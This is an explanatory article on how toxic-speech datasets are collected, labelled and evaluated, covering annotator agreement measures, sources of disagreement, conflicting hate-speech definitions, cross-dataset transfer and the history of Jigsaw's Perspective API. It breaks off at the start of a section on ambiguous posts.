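# Annotator bias, ambiguous labels and annotation guidelines in toxic-speech datasets

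## How toxic-speech datasets are labelled and how agreement is measured

Toxic speech covers hateful, abusive, offensive and harassing language. Hate speech is toxic speech that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. Platforms and researchers use software to find toxic speech because there is too much of it for people to read. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) cites a report that put the number of human moderators at Facebook at over 15,000 in 2020 and called for twice as many.

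Most software for detecting toxic speech consists of classifiers, which are programs that assign a post to a category such as "hateful" or "not hateful". To build one, people called annotators read thousands of posts and label each one. Developers then give the labelled posts to the classifier, which learns which features of the text go with which label.

A list of bad words cannot replace human annotators. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) sampled tweets containing terms from a hate-speech word list, and their annotators judged only 5% of them to be hate speech. Developers need labels for testing as well as training. Even a system that never trained on a dataset, such as a large language model following written instructions, has to be compared with human labels to measure how often it is right. A wrong label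 can therefore teach a classifier to make a mistake and also cause that mistake to be scored as correct in testing.

### From raw posts to a tested classifier

The first step is to collect posts, which is difficult because toxic ones are rare. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, found personal attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At that rate, 10,000 labelled comments contain about 90 attacks, which is very few for a classifier to learn from.

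Dataset makers look where toxic posts are more common, by searching for particular words or following particular accounts. This saves money but skews the sample. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* that a word list misses hate expressed in other words. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 public datasets and found that on average 36.7% of the posts in them were abusive, compared with probably less than 1% on real platforms.

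Next, dataset makers choose the categories. Some ask a single yes-or-no question and others use several labels, and their definitions of the same word can differ a good deal. A finer scheme gives more information only if each category gets enough posts and annotators can tell the categories apart.

Annotation guidelines are written instructions that tell annotators what each label means and how to decide hard cases. Dataset creators often revise them after a trial round. Rahman and colleagues rewrote theirs after noticing during the trial that annotators were marking a lot of pornography as hateful. Readers of a finished dataset often cannot check what the annotators were told. Of the 63 datasets Vidgen and Derczynski counted, 16 came with detailed guidelines, 20 had a brief summary and 27 had none.

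Datasets also differ in who labels them. Experts or trained workers labelled 28 of the 63 datasets, and crowd workers, whom a website pays a few cents per item, labelled 21. Most of the others mixed the two, used professional moderators or contained posts written for the dataset. "Expert" can mean a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice or an undergraduate with a little training. For 27 datasets, there is no published information about who the annotators were.

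Several annotators usually label each post independently. Rahman and colleagues paid about $5,000 for three labels on each of 9,667 tweets, or about 17 cents a label. This cost helps explain why datasets commonly have three labels per post. Annotators mostly see the post on its own. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets and found signs in only three that annotators saw the whole conversation.

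Dataset makers then combine the annotators' labels for each post. Most often they take a majority vote and treat the result as the correct label, called the gold label. Alternatively, they keep the share of annotators who chose each label, which researchers call a soft label.

In the last step, developers split the posts at random, train a classifier on one part and test it on another. Wulczyn and colleagues used three fifths of the posts for training, one fifth for adjusting the settings and one fifth for testing. The scores measure how well the classifier matches the gold labels, and a good overall score can hide a weak category. The 2017 classifier of Davidson and colleagues, a statistical model that is simple by present standards, scored 0.90 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy. Yet only 44% of the tweets it labelled hate speech had been given that label by a majority of annotators,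 and it missed 39% of the tweets that the majority had labelled hate speech.

### Four datasets that recur in the research

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, collected 136,052 tweets over two months by searching for slurs, hashtags, and phrases that often come up in arguments about women, immigrants or Islam. They labelled 16,914 of these themselves as racist, sexist or neither, using a list of eleven criteria. An outside annotator, a gender studies student, then reviewed their labels. All 1,972 tweets labelled racist came from nine users, and later analyses traced either 96% or 99% of them to a single account, so a classifier can do well on such data by learning one person's style.

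Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hateful. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used such terms, gathered 85.4 million of their tweets and sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three workers on the crowd platform CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. In total, 24,802 tweets received a majority label, and 76% of those were labelled offensive language.

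The dataset of Founta and colleagues is closer to ordinary Twitter traffic. They took tweets from an eleven-day stream in 2017 and chose seven eighths of their sample at random. The remaining "boosted" eighth contained tweets with a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. Five CrowdFlower workers labelled each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. About 4% of the labels in the random part were abusive or hateful, against almost half in the boosted part. The paper describes 80,000 tweets, but the released version has about 100,000, of which 91,951 were left after Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) removed duplicates for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Founta and colleagues also asked the workers about themselves. Two thirds were men, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% came from the United States.

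The fourth dataset comes from Wikipedia. Wulczyn and colleagues at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google sister company that studies online abuse, had at least ten CrowdFlower workers per comment judge whether 115,737 comments contained a personal attack. About a third of the comments were chosen at random. The rest were written by users blocked for attacking others, around the time of the block, and 16.9% of the comments in this group were attacks. Jigsaw also had Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and released them for a machine-learning competition on Kaggle. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments for this release. Each comment has six yes-or-no labels, including toxicity, threat and insult, each decided by majority vote.

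| Dataset | Posts | How chosen | Annotators | Labels per post | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | search terms | the two authors and an outside reviewer | one, then a review | kappa 0.84 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 tweets | terms from Hatebase | crowd workers | three or more | 92%, the platform's own score |
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 tweets (about 100,000 as released) | mostly random, one eighth boosted | crowd workers | five | at least four of five agreed on 55.9% of tweets |
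| Wulczyn and colleagues | 115,737 comments | a third random, the rest from blocked users | crowd workers | ten or more | alpha 0.45 |

The last column cannot be read downwards as a ranking. It holds four different measures, and only kappa and alpha correct for chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure is the percentage of posts to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random also agree some of the time, and they agree very often when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

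kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two annotators, A and B, each label 10 of 100 posts toxic, with 5 posts labelled toxic by both.

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not toxic | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

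The two annotators agree that 5 of the 100 posts are toxic and 85 are not, so observed agreement is 0.90. If each had instead labelled a tenth of the posts "toxic" at random, both would say "toxic" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "not toxic" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

If each annotator instead calls 50 posts toxic, and 45 of those posts are the same, they still agree on 90 posts, but chance agreement drops to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The difference is easier to understand from the posts that at least one annotator called toxic. The two agree on 5 of those 15 posts in the first case and on 45 of 55 in the second.

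In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two annotators checked 100 Reddit comments for personal attacks. They agreed on 96, but their kappa was only 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 87. Kappa therefore depends on how a dataset's makers collected their posts as well as on the annotators, so comparing kappas between a dataset with 5% toxic posts and one with 50% is risky.

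Davidson and colleagues report a 92% agreement score from CrowdFlower, but their own counts suggest lower agreement. Annotators were unanimous on about 66% of the tweets. If each tweet had exactly three labels, any two annotators agreed roughly 77% of the time. With three quarters of the tweets labelled "offensive", chance would give about 60% agreement, so a chance-corrected figure would be near 0.4. Agreement was weaker for hate speech, with a unanimous vote on only about a quarter of the tweets that a majority labelled as such.

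Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement here is how often two labels drawn at random from all the annotators' labels would differ. In the first example above, the annotators disagree on 10% of posts. They gave 20 "toxic" and 180 "not toxic" labels in total, so two labels drawn at random would differ 18.1% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

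Kappa and alpha give different results when one annotator is stricter than the other. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa bases its baseline on each annotator's own labelling habits, so a systematic difference between annotators can raise the score. In an invented example, two annotators each call 20 of 100 posts toxic, and 10 of those posts are the same. They agree on 80 posts, and both kappa and alpha are about 0.38. If one annotator instead calls 10 posts toxic and the other calls those 10 and 20 more toxic, they still agree on 80. Alpha stays at 0.38, but kappa rises to 0.41, even though one annotator now labels three times as many posts toxic as the other. Such a rise is undesirable when looking for annotator bias, a systematic difference in labels that follows from who annotators are or what they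 believe.

Alpha also has practical advantages for crowd work. Cohen's kappa handles two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa handles more but still treats all categories as unordered. Alpha takes any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, which matters when each worker sees only a small part of the data. It can also take account of the order of categories, so that on a scale from 0 to 3, a 2 against a 3 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated news articles on such a scale, and alpha was 0.76 when calculated with the order and 0.48 without it.

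Krippendorff usually advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for text-coding software, follows Krippendorff in listing both values as possible minimums and adds 0.900 for stricter purposes. An alpha calculated from a sample is also uncertain. For the alpha of 0.76 in the news example, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a range of 0.71 to 0.81 and a probability of about 95% that the true value was below 0.80.

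By this standard, the agreement of 0.45 on the Wikipedia comments is poor, though Wulczyn and colleagues describe it as in line with other crowdsourced work on toxic behaviour. The figure measures agreement between individual annotators. The merged labels are probably more repeatable than individual labels, because a majority vote of ten annotators varies less than one annotator's judgement.

Annotators can agree on labels that are wrong. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, treats agreement between people as weaker evidence than accuracy, which requires a trusted standard that rarely exists. For toxic speech, it is hard to see what that standard could be other than more human judgments. Annotators who share a background can also make the same mistakes. If the mostly non-American workers in the Founta dataset did not know an American idiom, they would tend to misread it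 in the same way. Dataset makers can also raise agreement without improving the labels, for instance by dropping difficult posts. Waseem and Hovy's coefficient of 0.84, the highest of the four, partly reflects their procedure, because their reviewer checked existing labels, whereas Hayes and Krippendorff require annotators to work independently. The high agreement did not prevent bias either. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found that a classifier trained on these labels classified tweets as sexist 1.7 times as often when their language was typical of Black users as when it was typical of white users.

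### Four sources of disagreement

A low kappa or alpha measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. Krippendorff's essay *Testing the Reliability of Content Analysis Data* (reposted 2020) mentions possible causes such as tired and inattentive annotators, ambiguous categories, different readings of a text and prejudice. For toxic speech, it helps to separate four similar sources of disagreement: careless error, unclear categories, unclear posts and real differences in values.

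The simplest labelling problem is careless error. In the Davidson data, a tweet that asked why nobody was boycotting a football team over its racist name was labelled hate speech, though the writer was arguing against racism. Davidson and colleagues think that annotators skimmed such tweets and reacted to single words. Tests catch some of these errors. Wulczyn and colleagues gave workers ten questions with known answers and removed the roughly 2% who scored below 70%. They also discarded labels where one worker had marked the same comment as both an attack and not an attack.

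Even careful annotators disagree when the instructions don't make clear where one label ends and the next begins. Founta and colleagues began with seven labels, including "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", whose definitions overlapped. They took 88 tweets that workers had already marked as inappropriate and asked between 10 and 20 people to label each one. Workers agreed strongly on only a few of them. They often applied "offensive" and "abusive" to the same tweets, so the researchers merged those two labels with "aggressive" and dropped "cyberbullying", which hardly anyone had chosen. In the next trial, on the original 300 tweets, at least four of five workers agreed on almost 70%. Founta and colleagues acknowledge that agreement rose partly because having fewer labels made the task easier.

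A post can be ambiguous even when the category is clear enough. Waseem and Hovy labelled as sexist a tweet that called something "horrible" and carried two hashtags, one for lemon tarts and one for an Australian cooking show. They knew that the show's hashtag often drew sexist attacks on the women who took part. Their reviewer, who saw no such context in the tweet, labelled it neither sexist nor racist. Most of their disagreements with the reviewer arose from context of this kind.

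Annotators who understand both the post and the label can still disagree because their values differ. Another tweet about the same show told a contestant that everyone else had worked hard too. Waseem and Hovy thought it singled out a woman, while the reviewer read it as a comment on the contestant's effort, unrelated to gender. A more exact definition of sexism might have produced one answer, but the two sides would presumably have chosen different definitions. Bhandari (2023) reports in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* that Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements over offensive language by cause and found that personal bias and swearing were the most common causes.

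These sources of disagreement overlap, and researchers can seldom tell from a single disputed label which one caused it. They can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If the same annotator labels the same post again, a careless mistake should often disappear, while a considered judgement should stay the same. Rahman and colleagues included this check in their task because annotators who disagree with each other may still each be self-consistent. Showing annotators the rest of the conversation tests whether the post was unclear, and rewriting the definition tests whether the category was unclear. Disagreement that remains after all three checks is the most likely to reflect a difference in values, and more careful labelling will not remove it.

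## How category definitions differ between datasets

Labels can conflict between datasets even when annotators follow their instructions perfectly, because the definitions differ. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language in 36 languages. The datasets' creators gave no definition for 23 of them, adopted an earlier one for 71, and wrote their own for the other 41.

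HateXplain is a widely used dataset of about 20,000 social media posts labelled hate speech, offensive or normal, but the exact definition it uses is unclear. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of moderation models, therefore uses the definition by Davidson and colleagues as a stand-in.

### What the categories cover

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six English datasets. Three were the tweets collected by Waseem and Hovy, the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, and the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released on Kaggle. The other three came from research competitions. HatEval has tweets about immigrants and women, AMI has tweets about women, and TRAC has Facebook posts labelled for aggression. Fortuna and her co-authors found no definitions for the Kaggle labels, so they assumed that Jigsaw had used the same ones as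 for Perspective, its free online service that scores how toxic a text is.

| Dataset or service | Category | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racist or sexist | any of eleven listed features, such as a slur or a negative stereotype of a minority |
| Davidson and colleagues | hate speech | expressing hatred towards a group, or intending to degrade, humiliate or insult its members |
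| Founta and colleagues | hateful | much the same, but based on attributes such as race, religion, disability or gender |
| Founta and colleagues | abusive | very rude or hurtful language that debases someone or something, or shows intense emotion |
| HatEval | hate speech | disparaging people for a characteristic such as race, gender or religion, with a detailed list for immigrants |
| TRAC | aggressive | open aggression, or an indirect attack that may be politely worded |
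| Perspective | toxic | rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive people out of a discussion |

Datasets differ in who can be a target of hate speech. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) checked 20 English datasets and found that 18 specify target groups. The dataset of Davidson and colleagues does not. Few definitions specify whether a socially dominant group can be a target. Four of the 20 restrict hate speech to non-dominant groups, while HateXplain includes white people. The Dynamic dataset, which people wrote to fool classifiers, excludes men, white people and heterosexuals. An insult to white men can therefore be hate speech in HateXplain but not in Dynamic.

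Intent is harder to judge than the target. Davidson and colleagues include language that is "intended to be derogatory", but their annotators saw only a short text and had to guess the writer's intent. Most of Waseem and Hovy's criteria describe features a reader can find in the text, but one covers tweets that seek to silence a minority, which also requires guessing the writer's purpose.

Other definitions depend on a post's effect, but they differ in which effect they consider. Perspective's definition depends on whether a post would make people leave the discussion. Many definitions of hate speech depend on whether it might lead third parties to hate or attack the target group. A calm, well-written call to deport a minority might drive nobody away but still lead to such hatred or attacks. Whether a post is "offensive" also depends on the audience, and Fortuna and her co-authors argue that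 a definition using the word should specify who would take offence.

Two of the most used datasets treat slurs in opposite ways. Waseem and Hovy count any tweet containing a racist or sexist slur as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues based their categories on the observation that people often use such words without attacking anyone, and they labeled many of those tweets "offensive" instead.

Definitions often include no exceptions for people who quote a slur to condemn it, or who use a slur that their own group has reclaimed. An annotator usually can't recognise reclaimed use without knowing who is speaking, but none of the 20 definitions that Khurana and colleagues checked takes the speaker into account.

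### One sentence under four definitions

The sentence "the refugees will live off our money" has no slur, threat or swear word, and its label differs across four of the definitions.

| Definition | Part that applies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | criticises a minority without a sound argument; negatively stereotypes a minority | yes, probably labelled "racist" |
| Davidson and colleagues | hatred, or an intention to degrade or insult | depends on the intent the annotator infers |
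| HatEval | presents a group as a threat to welfare or a competitor for government resources | yes |
| Perspective, toxicity | rude or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave | depends on which readers the annotator imagines |

HatEval's list describes this kind of sentence almost exactly, so its annotators have little to decide. Under the definition of Davidson and colleagues, one annotator may see contempt for refugees and another a crude prediction about public spending. The second annotator would probably choose "neither" rather than "offensive", because the sentence contains no offensive term.

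Under Perspective's definition, the answer depends on the reader, because a refugee might well leave the discussion while someone who shares the writer's view would not. Perspective also has a separate score for identity attacks, which covers negative comments that target someone because of their identity. That definition fits the sentence better. A researcher could therefore get different answers from Perspective depending on which score they choose.

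Changing one word in the sentence can change which definitions it meets. If "refugees" becomes "students", the sentence no longer fits Waseem and Hovy's list or HatEval's, but Perspective's definition of toxicity applies as before. If "refugees" becomes a slur, the sentence would probably get a positive label under all four definitions. The definitions agree more on blatant attacks than on polite hostility.

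### Why the law leaves room for judgement

Legal definitions also vary between countries. Khurana and colleagues, whose team included a criminal law scholar, explain that Belgian criminal law treats language as a basis for a protected group, while Dutch law does not. EU law requires member states to protect certain groups and lets them add others.

Even within one country, judges have to estimate from the context whether a statement is liable to incite hatred, violence or discrimination, or to insult a group. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the statement had an effect. Khurana and her co-authors report that courts find it difficult to make these estimates consistently.

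Dutch law gives politicians more freedom in public debate, so the same sentence may be lawful from one speaker and unlawful from another. The law also protects the members of a religion but leaves people wide freedom to attack the religion itself. Waseem and Hovy list #BanIslam as an example of a hashtag that marks a tweet as hateful. A lawyer could argue that the hashtag attacks a religion rather than its believers, although Khurana and her co-authors think it can clearly harm Muslims.

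International bodies also define hate speech differently. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions from international organisations and social media companies. The United Nations includes "pejorative or discriminatory language", which could cover the sentence about refugees. The Council of Europe's definition covers advocating, promoting or justifying hatred, and the sentence fits that less easily. *xList-Hate* emphasises that all the definitions combine a protected target with hostile content. They differ in how hostile the content has to be.

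### Similar names, different contents

Fortuna and her co-authors also tested whether categories with similar names contain similar posts. They used FastText, a program that turns each word into a list of 300 numbers and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. They averaged the numbers for the words in each post, then averaged the posts in each category to get the category's centroid. Two centroids are close together when their categories use similar vocabulary.

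The hate speech category used by Davidson and colleagues was close to HatEval's hate speech category and Jigsaw's "identity hate", but farther from Waseem and Hovy's categories of racist and sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy's sexism category was closer to Jigsaw's general "toxic" category than to AMI's misogyny category, although the definitions of sexism and misogyny are hard to tell apart. Jigsaw's "toxic" and TRAC's "aggression" were not close, although both are umbrella terms for bad behaviour online.

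Comparing centroids doesn't separate a difference in definition from a difference in subject, because both change the vocabulary. A second measure in the study, the distance between posts within a category, has the same problem. Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were the most alike, which Fortuna and her co-authors took as a sign of a well-defined category, but they may be alike because one account wrote nearly all of them.

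In a second experiment, they ran posts from all six datasets through Perspective and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the target posts and raises few false alarms. Perspective did best on the toxic and offensive categories, and worse on aggression, racism and threats. Its hate speech score was higher on the Davidson data than on HatEval, and lower still on Jigsaw's own comments.

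Part of this variation comes from differences in how much of each dataset is toxic. About 83% of the tweets in the Davidson data are hateful or offensive, so a program that labeled every tweet toxic would reach an F1 of about 0.91. The same program would score below 0.2 on Jigsaw's comments, about a tenth of which are toxic. The gap between the Davidson data and HatEval on hate speech is more informative, because HatEval had the larger share of hateful tweets in that comparison, which should have raised its score. A difference in definition could explain the gap, but so could the fact that Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by searching for known hateful terms, which software can easily detect.

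The study also found contradictions within a single dataset, Jigsaw's. Fortuna and her co-authors read the annotation instructions as making "obscene", "insult", "identity hate" and "threat" subtypes of "toxic". Yet 317 comments labelled obscene are not labelled toxic, and neither are 301 labelled as insults, 54 as identity hate and 22 as threats. If the same people answered every question, majority voting alone can't have caused this, because anyone who followed the scheme would have marked every obscene comment as toxic. Some annotators evidently thought that a comment could be obscene without being toxic. Perspective's definitions allow for that, since a friendly comment can contain a swear word without driving anyone away.

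Researchers also disagree about how the categories fit together. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) reviews 23 papers and records which terms each one treated as part of another. Fortuna and her co-authors treat toxicity as a type of offensive speech, while a 2021 project that merged more than 40 datasets treats offensive speech as a type of toxicity. One German competition made abuse a subtype of offence, and another paper used the two words as synonyms. Some of these statements were passing remarks, so they may reflect loose wording more than considered positions.

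Definitions also vary between datasets. In a 2021 German competition, toxic comments could include sarcasm and shouting in capital letters. One multilingual dataset described an abusive tweet as one "sounding dangerous". Someone who picks a dataset by its label name may get something quite different from what they expected.

### Merging datasets and testing across them

Researchers often merge datasets to get more training data, and must then decide whether offensive posts count as hateful. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), which draws on 16 datasets, counts them as hateful. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which covers 14 languages, counts them as not hateful. Counting offensive tweets as hateful raises the hateful share of the Davidson data from about 6% to about 83%.

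A classifier trained on carelessly merged datasets learns from similar posts with opposite labels. Merging can also make test scores harder to interpret. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* acknowledges that a broad "hateful" class may make a classifier seem better at finding hate than it is. But in a 2023 comparison, Antypas and Camacho-Collados found that classifiers trained on a combination of datasets performed best on new ones, so the added variety can outweigh the conflicting labels.

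Researchers usually look for mismatched definitions by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. Scores generally fall, but definitions are only part of the reason, since the second dataset may also cover other topics, come from another platform or contain a different share of toxic posts.

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained a classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. Software grouped the comments into 20 topics by vocabulary. Eleven of the topics were about running Wikipedia, such as deleting pages or citing sources, and they held 54% of the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

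The researchers then left those topics out of the training data. The classifier did as well as before on Wikipedia and got better at recognising both toxic and harmless tweets. No label or definition had changed, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of posts. Definitions probably matter too. The classifier did best on the tweets that Founta and colleagues labelled abusive, a category close to Wikipedia's "toxic", and worst on the sexist tweets of Waseem and Hovy. Topic may also explain some of that gap, because many of the sexist tweets were about women in sport.

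A dataset's written definition is a poor guide to what a classifier trained on it learns. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) listed what six datasets' definitions include and exclude, trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on about 3,000 short, simple sentences. They expected each classifier to reach at least 80% accuracy on everything its dataset's definition explicitly covers, but most fell short on several of those elements. The classifier trained on the Davidson data did well on incitement to violence but only moderately on incitement to hatred and on group insults, although the definition covers all three.

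The training data explained some of the failures. Waseem and Hovy's definition covers racism, but only 64 of their tweets contain the word "black", and 11 of those are labelled racist. The classifier trained on Dynamic wrongly treated attacks on white people as hate speech. Many of the hateful training posts that contain the word "white" claim white superiority, so the classifier may have learned to connect the word itself with hate.

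Classifiers did not transfer any better between datasets with similar definitions than between datasets with different ones. The Dynamic classifier transferred best, finding 90% of the hateful tweets in the Davidson data and 95% of the hateful posts in HateXplain. However, that part of the test counted only hateful posts, so flagging harmless posts did not lower a classifier's score.

The models behind all these results are small by present standards, and larger ones lose less performance when tested on a new dataset. Girón and colleagues trained models on HateXplain and tested them on four other datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. BERT, a language model from 2018, fell from 0.87 on HateXplain to an average of 0.69 on the other datasets. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025 with far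 more parameters, fell from 0.92 to 0.86. When trained on the larger Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Gemma fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

Large models did not always do well. The AUC of Mistral 24B, which is similar in size to Gemma, fell from 0.92 to 0.66 after training on HateXplain. AUC also misses one kind of mismatch between datasets. It measures whether a model ranks posts in the right order, so it stays the same if the only difference is that one dataset labels milder posts as toxic. That difference would still matter to a platform that has to decide which posts to remove.

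Two other papers also report mixed results. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the best models trained on artificially generated posts reached an F1 above 0.70 on three of four datasets, even though the datasets use different label schemes. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) reports only partial transfer from general hate speech to misogyny, so a model that does well on hate speech as a whole can still miss misogyny.

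### One shared definition or one for each purpose

Fortuna and her co-authors advise researchers to reuse existing categories and to show how any new one relates to them. In a 2021 survey, Poletto and colleagues went further by calling for shared frameworks and benchmarks. If everyone used the same definition, researchers could merge datasets safely and compare scores directly.

Wang and colleagues disagree. They argue that a definition of hate speech is what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a simplified picture of a social phenomenon that emphasizes what matters to the observer and leaves out the rest. No single definition can therefore be complete. They want researchers to design a definition for their purpose and write down the value judgements behind it.

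Different uses of toxic-speech labels can require different definitions. A forum may remove every insult to a group to keep discussion pleasant, while a police unit needs only posts that may break the law. If both trained classifiers on the same labels, one of the classifiers would flag the wrong set of posts. But each separate definition makes it harder to tell whether a new classifier is better or just follows a different rule.

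The scheme of Khurana and colleagues is a compromise. Dataset creators keep their own definition but build it from five shared questions:

1. Which groups can be targets?
2. Do dominant groups count, perhaps only for severe attacks such as calls for violence?
3. Does it matter who is speaking?
4. How does the text refer to the group: by a characteristic, a stereotype or a slur?
5. Which possible consequences count, such as violence, hatred, discrimination or insult?

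Only the fourth question has a fixed requirement. The text must connect the attack to the group in at least one of the three ways. "They should lock you up!" is a threat but not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. Adding a slur for that minority makes it hate speech. Dataset creators can also deliberately leave a question open, for example to learn which groups annotators themselves regard as targets.

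In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 definitions, two of them written by chatbots, into 14 elements. Four of these form a minimal definition: a form of communication, a target, problematic content and a characteristic that the writer attributes to the target's group. They advise against making "protected group" the test of hate speech, because that term needs its own definition, which varies with law and culture. Putting different combinations of the elements in language models' instructions changed how well the models detected hate speech, but not in a consistent direction.

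The disagreement may be narrower than the number of definitions suggests. *When Does Hate Transfer?* reports that most of its datasets share a broadly consistent idea of hate speech as an attack on people for a protected characteristic. A shared core definition, with each dataset stating its own rules for the disputed parts, therefore seems more realistic than one definition for everybody. This would work best if annotators recorded the parts separately. Someone who knows that a post contains a slur, targets a dominant group and makes no threat can apply their own rule to it, instead of relying on the rule someone else used to label it "hateful".

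The *xList-Hate* system works roughly this way, except that a language model answers the questions, ten for each post. The system then learns a simple set of yes-or-no rules for how a particular dataset combines the answers. With Mistral 24B and training on HateXplain, it reached an average AUC of 0.90 on the other datasets, compared with 0.66 for direct training. With training on Measuring Hate Speech, direct training was slightly ahead, at 0.91 to 0.90.

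### How Perspective's definition became a standard

While researchers debated definitions, many adopted Jigsaw's by using its Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google company, launched the free service in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 223 papers that used it. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to test language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training data for language models. Once large benchmarks relied on Perspective, researchers running new studies had to use it too, to get comparable results.

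The public definition calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave. The annotators worked from a looser rule that accepted either condition alone. Toxicity also does not always drive readers away. Hartmann and his co-authors cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Despite these problems, some researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility. On tweets from members of the US Congress, it reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human labels for incivility.

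The meaning of a score also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without giving researchers version numbers, so what it counted as toxic could change while the published definition stayed the same. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the openings toxic by 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023.

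Pozzobon and her co-authors then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. In the ranking from least to most toxic, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed. Researchers who compared a new model's fresh score with an older model's published one were partly comparing two versions of Perspective.

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Jigsaw's Perspective API rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jigsaw did not fully document its annotators or labelling procedure, so outsiders can measure this gap but can't trace its cause or establish whose views the scores reflect.

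Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and offers users no help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective measurement or use Perspective to compare a new model's output with an old one's. Comparing the two will require scoring both with a different tool, which is possible only if the old model's output has been kept.

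Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which gives future tools a fixed point of comparison. They also ask Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. Whether or not it does, Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will outlast Perspective, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on the comments that Jigsaw labelled for its Kaggle competitions. A researcher who switches to Detoxify therefore keeps much the same definition.

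## Posts that support more than one label

A post can support more than one label even under a clear definition, because annotators often need facts that the post does not contain. Suppose the guidelines define hate speech as an attack on people for belonging to a group. To apply this definition, an annotator has to know whether the writer is serious, who the target is, and whether the words are the writer's own. A tweet may not contain any of this information, so two careful annotators may guess differently and choose different labels.

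### What a post leaves out

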